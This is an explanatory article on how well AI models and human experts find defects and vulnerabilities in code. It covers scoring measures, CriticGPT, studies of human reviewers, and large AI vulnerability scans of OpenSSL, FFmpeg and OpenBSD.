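# Superhuman AI in Narrow Checking Tasks: Where It Holds and Where It Does Not

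## Checking tasks and how a checker is scored

A checking task means deciding whether an existing piece of work meets a standard and saying where it fails. Auditors do this with accounts, referees with scientific papers and programmers with one another's code. In software, programs have done part of the checking for decades. Large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a growing share of it. On some checks they find errors that human experts missed for years, but on others they do poorly. How well a model appears to perform depends heavily on what the check requires and how people score the answers. Most of the vocabulary comes from software, where people can often test a claim about the work by running the code.

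### The work, the standard and the verdict

A checking task has three parts. The work is whatever the checker examines, such as a program, a proof or a medical record. The standard is what the checker compares the work against. Sometimes people have written it down, as a specification or the statement of a theorem, but often the checker must infer what the work is for. In those cases, the familiar claim that checking is easier than making seems less certain. The verdict is the checker's answer. It may be just a yes or no, but a useful verdict usually contains findings, which are claims that the work departs from the standard at a particular place. Any such departure is a defect, which programmers call a bug. A vulnerability is a software defect that an attacker could use to do harm.

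In an invented example, a parcel company has a C program that prints address labels. A programmer submits a pull request (a proposed code change that colleagues review before anyone merges it) to add the customer's delivery note to the label. Her dozen new lines reserve a 64-byte buffer (a block of memory), refuse any note of more than 64 characters, and copy the note into the buffer. The limit is one character too high, because C marks the end of a text with an extra zero byte. A note of exactly 64 ordinary characters therefore takes up 65 bytes, and the last one overwrites memory that the program uses for something else.

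In a narrow check on this change, the checker determines whether any delivery note can make the new lines write outside the buffer. That is the only kind of error to look for, and running the program on a 64-character note while watching the memory settles whether a finding is right.

In general review, the reviewer judges whether the company should accept the change. She needs to know that customers put door codes in their delivery notes, and that couriers leave parcels on doorsteps where anyone can read the label. She may also think that the program should shorten long notes instead of refusing them, or that the new lines duplicate a function the company already has. Running the program can't settle any of this. A checker could answer the memory question perfectly without mentioning the door codes, which would still be on the label after the programmer corrected the length limit. Many questions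 fall between these two kinds, such as whether the change does what it is described as doing.

### How people and programs check code

Human code review began as formal inspection, with fixed roles and a meeting. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes a much lighter modern form, in which a few colleagues read the change in their own time and quickly send back comments on design and maintenance as well as defects.

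A static analyser is a program that checks source code without running it and outputs warnings. *Evaluating Bug Finders*, by Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues, describes techniques that range from matching simple patterns to following the flow of control and data through the program. On the label program, an analyser could compare the size of the buffer with the longest note that the length test lets through. By Rice's theorem (1951), no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. For such properties, developers can build an analyser that only gives false warnings, or one that only misses faults, but not one that never errs. Many practical tools make both kinds of error. *Evaluating Bug Finders* also notes that static analysers cannot find some design weaknesses at all, because recognising them takes context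 that the tool does not have.

Fuzzing tests a program by repeatedly running it on inputs its developers may not have expected. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes a loop in which the fuzzer generates an input, runs the program on it, and passes the run to a "bug oracle", a program that determines whether the run violated a stated policy. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reached and use that record to choose the next inputs. The policy is the standard for this kind of check, so it determines which defects the fuzzer can detect. Early fuzzers tested only whether the program crashed. One stray byte in the label program may well cause no crash, so a fuzzer with that policy could miss the defect. Developers therefore often build the program with a sanitizer, extra code that monitors the program as it runs and reports,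 for example, illegal memory access. With a suitable sanitizer, the fuzzer catches the error the first time it generates a 64-character note, which it may never do.

Formal proof does not depend on particular inputs. Engineers state in logic what the program must do, then prove that the code does it in every case the statement covers. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware), point out that this can establish the absence of bugs, whereas testing only reveals their presence. If the assumptions hold, a proof that the code follows its specification also excludes whole classes of common programming errors, such as buffer overruns in C, as seL4's *What the Proof Implies* explains. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists considerable assumptions, including that about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version are correct and that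 the hardware works as specified. The seL4 project also acknowledges that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not capture. A proof about the label program would show that no note overruns the buffer, but it would not cover door codes unless someone had included them in the specification.

The newest method is the language-model agent, a language model that can use tools. At each step it opens a file, searches the code base or runs a command, then uses the result to choose its next step. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) lists discovering, locating, classifying, prioritising and validating vulnerabilities among the uses of such agents. For reviewing a pull request, Yang and colleagues give the agent a copy of the code base, the change, and the change's title and description, and the agent lists its findings, most severe first. It can run the code,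 but the agents they observed seldom did so and spent most of their turns reading and searching. In that respect an agent works more like a human reviewer than like a fuzzer. Its instructions can name almost any standard to check against, but the method does not guarantee a correct answer.

### Recall, precision and severity

Recall is the share of the defects present that a checker finds. Precision is the share of the checker's findings that are correct. A false alarm is a finding that turns out not to be a defect of the kind claimed. As formulas:

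- recall = true findings ÷ (true findings + missed defects)
- precision = true findings ÷ (true findings + false alarms)

It is easy to raise precision or recall at the expense of the other, so people need to see both. A checker that flags every function in a program has 100% recall but is useless. Reporting a single glaring defect gives 100% precision, even if the checker misses every other defect. Where reviewers have time for only a few findings, Yang and colleagues use recall@k, the share of review tasks in which the known defect appears among the checker's top *k* findings.

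Plain recall and precision don't measure severity, the amount of harm a defect can do. Suppose a program contains nine misspelt error messages and one flaw that lets strangers read customers' addresses. A checker that finds all the misspellings but misses the flaw has a recall of 90%. Somebody still has to triage the findings, which means sorting the real from the false and the serious from the trivial.

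### Why rare defects lower precision

Precision depends on both the checker and how common defects are in the material. For example, a code base might have 10,000 functions, 100 of them defective. The checker has a recall of 80%, and it wrongly flags 2% of the sound functions.

| | Defective functions | Sound functions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
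| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The checker finds 80 of the 100 defects. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 sound functions, which makes 198 false alarms. Its precision is therefore 80 out of 278, or about 29%. Roughly seven in ten findings are wrong, even though the checker correctly passes 98% of sound functions, because sound functions outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1.

In general, if *p* is the share of items that are defective, *r* the recall and *f* the share of sound items that the checker flags, then

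precision = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Raising recall to 100% brings precision in the example to only about 34%, while cutting *f* from 2% to 0.2% brings it to about 80%. On a test set in which half the functions were defective, the original checker would have a precision of about 98%, with no change in recall or *f*. Delaitre and colleagues warn of this effect in test sets that pair each defective piece of code with a repaired version, where a tool that flags everything still has 50% precision. They address it with a measure called discrimination, which credits a finding only if the tool does not report the same defect in the repaired version.

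Statisticians call neglecting this effect the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both the sick and the healthy, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He then considers a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about twenty of them from intrusions. Even a detector that missed nothing could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He expected that if few alarms were real, the person on duty would quickly learn to ignore them all. UT Austin's lecture *Intrusion Detection* uses the same 1% base rate as the code example and shows that about 92% of alarms are false when the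 detector is right 90% of the time.

A checker with 29% precision can still be useful. The owner of the code base now has 278 functions to examine instead of 10,000, and each is about 29 times as likely to be defective as a function picked at random. Only about 0.2% of the unflagged functions are defective, but this rate needs to be interpreted more cautiously because only 1% of all the functions were defective to begin with.

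### Why recall requires known defects

Computing precision requires someone to judge whether each finding is a real defect, and computing recall also requires knowing how many defects the code contains. The invented example gives that number, but nobody has it for a real code base, where 80 confirmed findings could mean a recall of 80% if the code contains 100 defects or 8% if it contains 1,000. Kashyap, Ruchti and colleagues (2019) note in *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* that listing every bug in a non-trivial program is hard, perhaps impossible, and Delaitre and colleagues mark recall as not computable on ordinary production software.

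People can run a known-defect test, which uses work containing defects they planted or later confirmed and computes recall on those defects alone. For an exercise for static analysers, NIST (2023), the United States standards institute, took existing bugs from bug trackers and the National Vulnerability Database and injected others. Kashyap and colleagues automate the planting. Their system runs a real program on its own tests and records the values of variables at each statement. It then searches the record for a point where the conditions for a standard type of bug hold, and inserts the bug there. For example, where a pointer is null, it inserts code that misuses the pointer. Every planted bug comes with an input that reaches it.

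Planted defects are plentiful and known to be defects, but they may not resemble the mistakes that programmers make. Defects from a project's history are real mistakes, but because somebody has already found them, recall on them may be a poor guide to recall on defects that everyone has missed. Kashyap and colleagues also want the method that creates the test to be independent of the methods under test, since otherwise both may miss the same defects and the score will not show it. If the scorer compares findings only with a list of known defects, a real defect missing from the list earns the checker no credit and may even count as a false alarm.

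### What a reproducer settles and leaves open

A reproducer is an input or short program that triggers a claimed defect when run. For the label program, it could be a text file with a 64-character note. Google's *Glossary* for OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service for open-source software, defines a reproducer as a test input that causes a specific bug to reproduce, and *Reproducing OSS-Fuzz issues* describes its use. The developer runs the program on the file, sees the failure, changes the code and runs the program on the file again. This makes triage much less dependent on argument, because a sceptical colleague can repeat the run instead of weighing the checker's reasoning.

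The demonstration holds for one build of the program in one setting, and some bugs appear only in 32-bit builds or only in 64-bit ones. The detector can also be wrong. MemorySanitizer, which looks for uses of uninitialized memory, will report crashes where there is no defect if developers build only part of a program with it. A reproducer also doesn't identify the cause of a crash. *Syzbot 7 years of continuous kernel fuzzing* (2023), a set of slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, notes that one reproducer may trigger several unrelated bugs, and that using a reproducer to trace a bug through a project's history can lead to the change that exposed the bug instead of the one that introduced it.

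A missing reproducer does not refute a finding either. Google's documentation for syzbot, a system that continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel, calls reproducers "best-effort" and explains why a real crash may have none. The crash may depend on the exact timing of parallel operations, on state the kernel has accumulated over a long run, or on a coincidence that never recurs.

A reproducer that works every time does not establish how severe a bug is. The 64-character note proves that the label program writes one byte where it should not. The severity depends on what the program keeps in the neighbouring memory and on whether the company's order form lets a customer enter a note that long.

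## What "superhuman" means for a checker

A checker is superhuman if it does better than qualified human experts at the same task on a stated measure. Whether it qualifies often depends on the choice of experts and measure. The experts could be contractors who have never seen the program before or the few people who know it best. The measure could be how many defects the checker finds, how quickly or cheaply it finds them, or whether it finds one that is unusually hard to see.

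### Which people the machine beats

The easiest claim to test is that a machine beats typical paid reviewers. Researchers hire the kind of people a company would hire, give them and the machine the same work, and compare the results. The findings apply to similar reviewers working under similar conditions.

A different claim is that the machine beats the people who reviewed a particular piece of work. The evidence is usually a defect they missed. Suppose the parcel company's reviewer approved the new lines and a model later pointed out the 65th byte. The model did better on that change, but the reviewer may have had only ten minutes and spent them on the door codes. Reviewers often let defects through. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, note that many open-source projects require code review and still find large numbers of vulnerabilities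 after release. The comparison is also unfair if it counts only defects that the reviewers missed. Their recall on that list is zero by construction, so a machine that finds even one defect wins. The list leaves out every defect that the reviewers caught and the machine would have missed.

To show that a machine beats the best experts given equal time, someone has to test them against each other and define "equal time." A company can run fifty copies of a model in parallel for an hour. That counts as one hour if the company cares about how soon the work is finished, or fifty if it cares about how much the work costs.

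The strongest claim is that the machine finds defects no expert would find in any amount of time. Experts' failures so far cannot prove this, though a single expert finding the defect would refute it. Taken literally, the claim is also false of most defects that a specific input can trigger, since a person with unlimited time could try inputs until the program failed. A more useful version sets a budget, such as the most time that anyone would pay an expert to spend. Flaws in long-audited software are the natural evidence for that version, but earlier auditors may have known of a flaw without reporting it. A reader commenting on *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), which concerns a widely used encryption library, asked how anyone could know that earlier auditors had missed the flaws and not simply kept them secret.

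### What the machine does better

Recall is the obvious measure, but it averages over easy and hard defects. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight agents on finding vulnerabilities that particular code changes had introduced. Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of them, and three other agents came close enough that chance could explain the differences. The researchers also grouped the vulnerabilities by how many of the other agents found each one. Seven of the eight agents found at least 90% of the vulnerabilities that nearly all the others found. When only a few others found a vulnerability, the top four agents caught about half and the other four caught at most 20%. A test made up mostly of easy defects would have hidden most of that gap. Together, the eight agents still missed 23 vulnerabilities.

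Findings per hour can favour a different kind of checker. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) reports a benchmark from Snyk, a company that sells a static analyser for security flaws (SAST is short for static application security testing). The analyser scanned 20 applications in 8 minutes, or about 5 seconds for each known vulnerability it found. Most of the AI configurations took between 107 and 942 seconds per vulnerability, so they found roughly 4 to 34 an hour against the analyser's 720. Snyk has an interest in the comparison, but a faster analyser would not be surprising. Such programs outpaced human readers long before language models existed, and few people would call them superhuman reviewers because of their speed.

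Findings per dollar depends on what the buyer includes in the bill. If a search costs *C* and produces *n* findings with precision *q*, and someone spends *t* dollars' worth of time judging each finding, then

cost per true finding = (*C* + *nt*) ÷ (*nq*).

In a hypothetical case, searching a code base with a model costs $40 and produces 50 findings, ten of them correct. That is $4 per correct finding. If an engineer's time to judge each finding costs $20, the total rises to $1,040, or $104 per correct finding. An expert who works for 20 hours at $80 an hour and finds twelve defects costs about $133 per defect. The model is still cheaper, but by much less than when the engineer's time is left out. If only seven findings had been correct, the expert would have been cheaper.

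The hardest flaw a checker has found is better evidence of its capability than of its reliability. A checker that finds a flaw experts missed for years may overlook an obvious one in the next file. People also tend to hear about the successful searches and not about the ones that found nothing. Someone deciding whether to drop a human check needs to know how reliable the checker is.

### CriticGPT and paid reviewers

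OpenAI ran an early test of the claim about typical paid reviewers. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of the GPT-4 language model that critiqued code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. These people had more trouble spotting ChatGPT's mistakes as the mistakes became subtler, and CriticGPT was meant to help them.

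To train it, the researchers needed code with known mistakes. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a bug by hand, and wrote feedback as if they had just caught it. They then compared several critiques of the altered code. Because each contractor had planted the bug, they could easily tell whether a critique had caught it. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the critique contained a trivial complaint or an invented problem.

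The researchers used the same procedure to compare models with people. The models caught more of the inserted bugs than the human critics, who were contractors OpenAI paid to review code. The setting was narrow. Altered answers in the training data averaged only about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a critic saw one short piece of code with no surrounding code base to explore.

The researchers also tested the critics on natural bugs, which are mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier contractor had caught. These were easier to catch and less severe than the planted bugs.

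The study's best-known figure, 63%, is reported in two ways. The announcement describes it as how often contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's, while other accounts describe it as how often they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by humans. Both are right, because the researchers made both comparisons on naturally occurring bugs and got nearly the same result.

| Comparison | Share preferring the critic named first |
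|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a human | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| Human with CriticGPT against a human alone | 60.4% |

The 63% figure is the share of comparisons in which contractors preferred the model's critique to the human's, not the share of bugs the model caught. They preferred the human's critique in more than a third of the comparisons, and they could prefer a critique for reasons other than the bugs it caught. According to OpenAI, CriticGPT did better than ChatGPT partly because it made fewer trivial complaints and invented fewer problems. Contractors also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. They agreed much more often on whether a critique had caught a particular planted bug, so the result on planted bugs is more reliable.

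The human critics reported far fewer nonexistent problems than either model did, though CriticGPT reported fewer than ChatGPT. In one example OpenAI published, CriticGPT correctly flagged an insecure test for whether a file was inside a permitted folder, but exaggerated the seriousness of other points in the same code.

The researchers could trade false alarms against missed bugs. For each piece of code, they had CriticGPT generate 28 candidate critiques and scored them with a reward model, trained to predict how people will rate an output. They adjusted each score according to how many problems the critique highlighted. When the adjustment favoured longer lists, the chosen critiques caught more bugs but also reported more spurious ones. CriticGPT's recall therefore depended on the setting, and a fair comparison with people would have to state the false alarms at the same setting.

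Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone but invented fewer, so in this experiment the humans mainly improved precision. No setting of the model alone gave as good a balance between catching real bugs and avoiding invented ones.

CriticGPT also did well against people who had already reviewed the work, finding hundreds of real errors that they had missed. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers, most of them unrelated to code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it claimed to find a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the critique in hand, and in 24% of those cases the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because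 the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and reading a critique may itself make a person stricter.

The results were worse on hard problems. In a separate experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a competitive programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed and could not run the code. Critiques from an early critic model, which was about the same size as GPT-4, did not significantly help them.

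The study supports the claim that a 2024 model had higher recall than typical paid reviewers on short pieces of code. It did not test the model against the best experts, and the researchers accepted that some people could outperform the models. OpenAI later wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical deployment. The reviewer OpenAI built afterwards can search a whole code base and run code.

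### How many defects people find

In controlled experiments, professionals who know that a program contains faults still miss many of them, which suggests that OpenAI's contractors were not simply careless.

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) studied 42 advanced students and 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The study used four programs of at most 365 lines each, with 34 known faults in total. The original programmers had made some of the faults, and the researchers planted others. Each professional checked three of the programs, using a different method on each.

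In code reading, the programmer works out what each small piece of the program computes, combines the pieces into a description of the whole, and compares that description with the specification, all without running anything. In functional testing, the programmer sees only the specification, chooses inputs from it and checks the output. Structural testing starts from the source code, and the programmer picks inputs that between them make every statement run at least once. The professionals' averages were:

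| Method | Faults found per program | Faults found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 5.09 | 3.33 |
| Functional testing | 4.47 | 1.84 |
| Structural testing | 3.25 | 1.82 |

Across the three methods, the professionals found 49.8% of a program's faults on average and spent about 2.75 hours on each program. The results for code reading imply a recall of about 60%, even though the programs had no comments. Individual results ranged from none of the faults to all of them. A machine with 70% recall on these programs would have done comfortably better than the average professional but worse than those who found every fault.

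The professionals overrated their work, believing on average that they had found 75.1% of the faults. How well people judged themselves depended on the method. In *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies* (1997), Basili recalls that the code readers correctly estimated they had found about half the faults, while the functional testers wrongly thought they had found nearly all of them. After the experiment, more than 90% of the participants still considered functional testing the best method.

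Part of the problem was attention. When the professionals ran the programs, the inputs they chose made about 62% of the faults visible in the output, but the professionals reported only about 70% of those visible faults. Poor choice of inputs cannot explain the ones they missed, because those faults were already visible in the output.

Basili and Selby found no relationship between how long people spent and how many faults they found. But people chose when to stop, and those who were struggling may have carried on longest, so the result does not rule out that more time would have helped. Experience made a modest difference, with the eight most senior professionals finding an average of 5.0 faults per program, against 3.9 for the most junior group.

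How well reviewers read also depends on what they expect to happen next. After the experiment, NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory made code reading part of its normal process, but defects fell very little. Basili suspected that developers were reading carelessly because they expected testing to catch whatever they missed. A follow-up experiment supported him: developers who could not test their code afterwards read it more effectively than those who knew they could. On a later NASA project, two developers read all the code, but only 26% of the faults were caught by both. Basili took this as a sign that they were not applying the technique well. The low overlap also means that a machine could find more faults than either reader but fewer than the two combined.

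When researchers hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, none found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, a trade-off similar to the one OpenAI's researchers found with CriticGPT.

In an online experiment, 146 participants, mostly software developers, reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. They were much more likely to notice the flaw when the code made an attack easy to picture. Some who had missed it found it after the researchers warned them about it, although many still could not. Instructions therefore matter in any comparison between a model and a human reviewer. A model told to look for vulnerabilities has a narrow check to perform, while a colleague reading a pull request may be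 thinking about design, naming and whether the change is needed at all. If the model finds more vulnerabilities, some of its advantage may come from having been told what to look for.

### Experts and models against the clock

To test whether a model beats the best experts given equal time, researchers would give both the same code, instructions and number of hours, then score the findings without knowing who made them. Benchmarks can supply part of this test. CRBugBench, for example, includes a human baseline for code review. There is no known trial in which leading experts and models from 2025 or 2026 checked the same code under a time limit, though one may well exist.

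Penetration testers try to break into working computer systems, with the owner's permission, and report the weaknesses they used. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), professionals and AI agents attacked the same systems. Together, the professionals found 49 distinct vulnerabilities that the researchers confirmed. Each person found between 3 and 13, including at least one critical flaw that gave them system or administrator access.

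The human testers kept submitting findings throughout the period allowed, but most of the agents ended their runs early. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped in under 20 minutes, and another agent, CyAgent, stopped in just under two hours. ARTEMIS kept working for much longer, usually with longer gaps between submissions than the human testers had. A rule of equal time makes little practical difference to an agent that stops after 20 minutes. Its developers could restart it, but the contest would then partly test how well they manage it. Among the human professionals, active time did not correlate with success.

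Most of the vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two of the professionals, and the most successful person found barely a quarter of the group's total. An agent with 14 confirmed findings would have beaten every individual but found less than a third as many vulnerabilities as the group. The owner of the systems would be wrong to replace the whole group with that agent because it ranked first.

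The owner also cannot count on making up the difference by adding more agents. In the code-review test with eight agents, the four weaker ones together found only one vulnerability that the four leaders had missed. The two results make it risky to assume that several machine checkers will find as wide a range of problems as several people. They do not show that people are more varied than machines, because a single code change offers much less room for different discoveries than a network of computers.

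## Searching code for flaws that experts missed

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Other companies have run similar searches on widely used software, and some report hundreds or thousands of flaws. Each search is close to a narrow check because the AI agents look only for vulnerabilities, and running the program can settle many of their claims.

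### How an agent scan proceeds

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes scans in which Anthropic placed each agent in a container, cut off from the internet, with the program and its source code. The agent's instructions amounted to one paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. Most of the engineering goes into the steps around that request. Published scans differ in detail but follow much the same sequence, which the label program from earlier can illustrate.

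The first step is to divide the code. Carlini and colleagues had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that parses raw data from the internet gets a 5. Each agent then focused on a different file, starting with the highest rated, so hundreds of agents were less likely to report the same flaw. In the label program, the file that copies delivery notes would score high because customers write the notes. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a system called NOVA that divides the work by path instead. Zou (2026) explains in *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* that NOVA identifies where outside input enters a program and where the program does something dangerous, such as running a command. The agents then check the paths between the two.

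Next, the agent reads its part of the code and forms a hypothesis, such as "a note of exactly 64 characters passes the length test but takes up 65 bytes". Hypotheses can also come from old flaws. A pipeline that OpenAI describes starts from the CVE catalogue, a public list that gives each disclosed vulnerability a number. The pipeline extracts the pattern behind each old vulnerability and searches other code for the same mistake.

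The agent then checks the hypothesis by tracing the data through the program, from the point where an outsider controls it to the suspect line. Code along the way may make the flaw harmless, for example if the order form cuts every note to 50 characters.

If the trace supports the hypothesis, the agent builds a reproducer and runs it. If the run shows nothing wrong, it can add debugging code, revise the hypothesis and try again. The programmer who committed the flawed OpenBSD code in 1998 has since repeated the search on that code with other models. In an article for APNIC (2026), he describes the same practice of forming hypotheses by reading code and accepting them only after a run confirms them.

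The last step is to remove duplicates and weak findings. One agent might report the label program's length test and another might report the line that copies the note, but these are the same defect because correcting the limit fixes both. Carlini and colleagues also gave each report to a fresh agent and asked whether the flaw was real and interesting, which filtered out technically valid flaws that would affect almost nobody. People usually review the remaining reports.

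### Why large searches favour machines

Large programs contain more code than experts can read closely. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI*, OpenAI's agents scanned about 2.8 million lines of the Linux kernel in October 2026 and produced a list of possible flaws within 12 hours. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 14,000 hours, or about seven working years, to read that much code once. The agents covered only 7% of the kernel, having set aside the parts that ordinary users cannot reach or that matter little for security.

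People also have limited attention, so they tend to skip cases that seem too unlikely to matter. Mythos Preview found a flaw that depends on such a case in FFmpeg, a library that decodes video for many large services. FFmpeg can divide a video frame into slices, and it keeps a table recording which slice each part of the frame belongs to. The highest number the table can hold, 65,535, means "no slice". Real frames have only a handful of slices, but if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536, one slice gets the number that means "no slice". The decoder then treats a neighbouring block that does not exist as part of that slice, and writes outside its memory.

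The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability when programmers reorganised the code in 2010. Fuzzers had run FFmpeg on enormous numbers of generated videos without exposing it. To do so, a fuzzer would have to produce a frame with thousands of times the usual number of slices, and its records of which code each input reached might not show that adding slices was useful. An agent can notice the mismatch by reading the code and then construct the frame. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical, however, and thought an attacker would struggle to turn it into a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to do harm).

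A model can also search the same code many times at low cost. A person who rereads a file remembers having judged it sound, but a new run of a model starts without the earlier conclusion and may follow a different lead. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the cost of the whole search is the fairer figure.

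### Recall over repeated runs

Suppose that a single run finds a particular defect with probability *p*, and that each run is independent of the others. The chance that *k* runs all miss the defect is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and

expected recall after *k* runs = the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over all the defects.

In an invented program, half the defects are easy, with *p* = 0.5, and half are hard, with *p* = 0.05.

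| Runs | Easy defects found | Hard defects found | Recall overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 27.5% |
| 4 | 94% | 19% | 56% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 64% | 82% |

Four runs double the recall, mainly by finding easy defects that the first run missed. The next sixteen runs add 26 percentage points, nearly all from the hard defects. Applying the average *p* of 0.275 to every defect would overestimate recall, predicting 72% after four runs and almost 100% after twenty. The formula has to calculate each defect's chance of being found and then average the results, because extra runs add nothing for defects that earlier runs have already found. If the model cannot recognise a defect at all, *p* is zero for that defect and no number of runs will find it.

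In 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested several models on vulnerabilities he had already found in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. The results show how small *p* can be. Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* reports that OpenAI's o3 found one of these flaws in 8 runs out of 100, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. With *p* at 0.08, it takes 28 runs to have a 90% chance of finding the flaw, and with *p* at 0.03 it takes 76. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may still have had some chance of finding it, since a model with a *p* of 0.02 would miss the flaw in all 100 runs about 13% of the time.

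During the same tests, o3 found a flaw that Heelan had not known about. Heelan writes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that he used only the model, without tools or an agent framework. The agents of 2026 can also run the code, so many of them can test whether a suspected flaw is real, which o3 could not do in Heelan's tests.

### Tests on flaws that are already known

AISLE, which sells AI systems for finding vulnerabilities, has built a test that directly measures how repeated attempts affect the detection of known defects. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) uses 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's own system had found in eight open-source projects, along with versions of the code that still contained them. Ten small, inexpensive language models each made four attempts to find each vulnerability. A finding counted only if it identified the same piece of code, cause,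 condition for an attack and harm as the known vulnerability. A larger model scored the findings without being told which model had produced them.

The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws (68%) in four attempts. Each model found about 12 to 20 more flaws in four attempts than in one, but repetition still helped less than the formula would suggest. Under the statistical model that Simecek and colleagues fitted to the results, repeated attempts by one model at the same flaw had the same outcome more often than independent attempts would, so further attempts found fewer new flaws.

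Spreading twelve attempts over three cheap models would find 70 flaws for $66, whereas four attempts with GPT-5.6 luna found 65 for $128. All ten models together missed ten flaws, despite 80 attempts at each flaw. The type of code mattered more than the choice of model. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript projects, 63% in PHP and only 31% in C, the language of OpenSSL and most operating systems. The researchers suspect that in the C projects the evidence for a flaw is often outside the files the model was examining.

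The 68% overstates what these models would find on their own. Simecek and colleagues told each model which files to examine (one to seven files, with a median total of 911 lines), and choosing those files is a large part of the work in a real scan. An AI system had already found every flaw in the test, which may favour similar systems. The flaws are also public, so the models may have seen some in training. However, none of the ten models was among the strongest available, and a stronger one might well do better. No human experts took the test.

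Other tests do make the model search. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark (2026)* gives agents a whole code base and only the general type of the flaw, then checks whether they can name the files that the repair changed. Like other known-defect tests, it cannot score findings outside its list of known flaws. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the United States defence research agency DARPA, automated systems had to find and repair flaws that the organisers had inserted in open-source programs. They also found real flaws that the organisers had not inserted.

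### What the largest searches found

#### OpenSSL

OpenSSL encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, and its code had been through years of human review, fuzzing and static analysis. AISLE found three of the four vulnerabilities that OpenSSL's maintainers announced in autumn 2025. In its own account, *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, AISLE says it also found all twelve in a later announcement. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers did not know about.) The maintainers published the flaws under CVE numbers, which is evidence independent of AISLE that they are real.

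The twelve-of-twelve figure shows that AISLE's system was finding more flaws than anyone else who was reporting them to OpenSSL at the time, which is impressive given how many people have an interest in that code. It does not show that the system found every flaw in the code, because the maintainers could announce only flaws that somebody had found.

#### Mythos Preview and OpenBSD

The OpenBSD flaw is in the code that tracks data sent over the internet. The receiving computer acknowledges what has arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps still missing. An acknowledgement can close a gap, which OpenBSD then deletes from the list, or reveal a new one, which it attaches to the end. If one acknowledgement did both while the list held a single gap, OpenBSD would delete that gap, try to attach the new one to the deleted entry, and crash.

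This should be impossible, because the acknowledged stretch would have to start both before the old gap and after everything the receiver had acknowledged so far. But the program never checked that the starting point was plausible, and it compared positions using 32-bit numbers, which wrap around when they get too large. An attacker could satisfy both conditions by choosing a starting point about two billion places away. The missing check was usually harmless by itself, so a reviewer who noticed it might reasonably have moved on. The flaw let a stranger repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted connections.

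OpenBSD has since patched the flaw, but most of Anthropic's claim was much harder to check. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had found thousands more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of these by 7 April 2026, and Anthropic could not responsibly publish the unpatched ones. For some, it published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports, which will let it prove later that it had the reports at the time, but not that they were correct.

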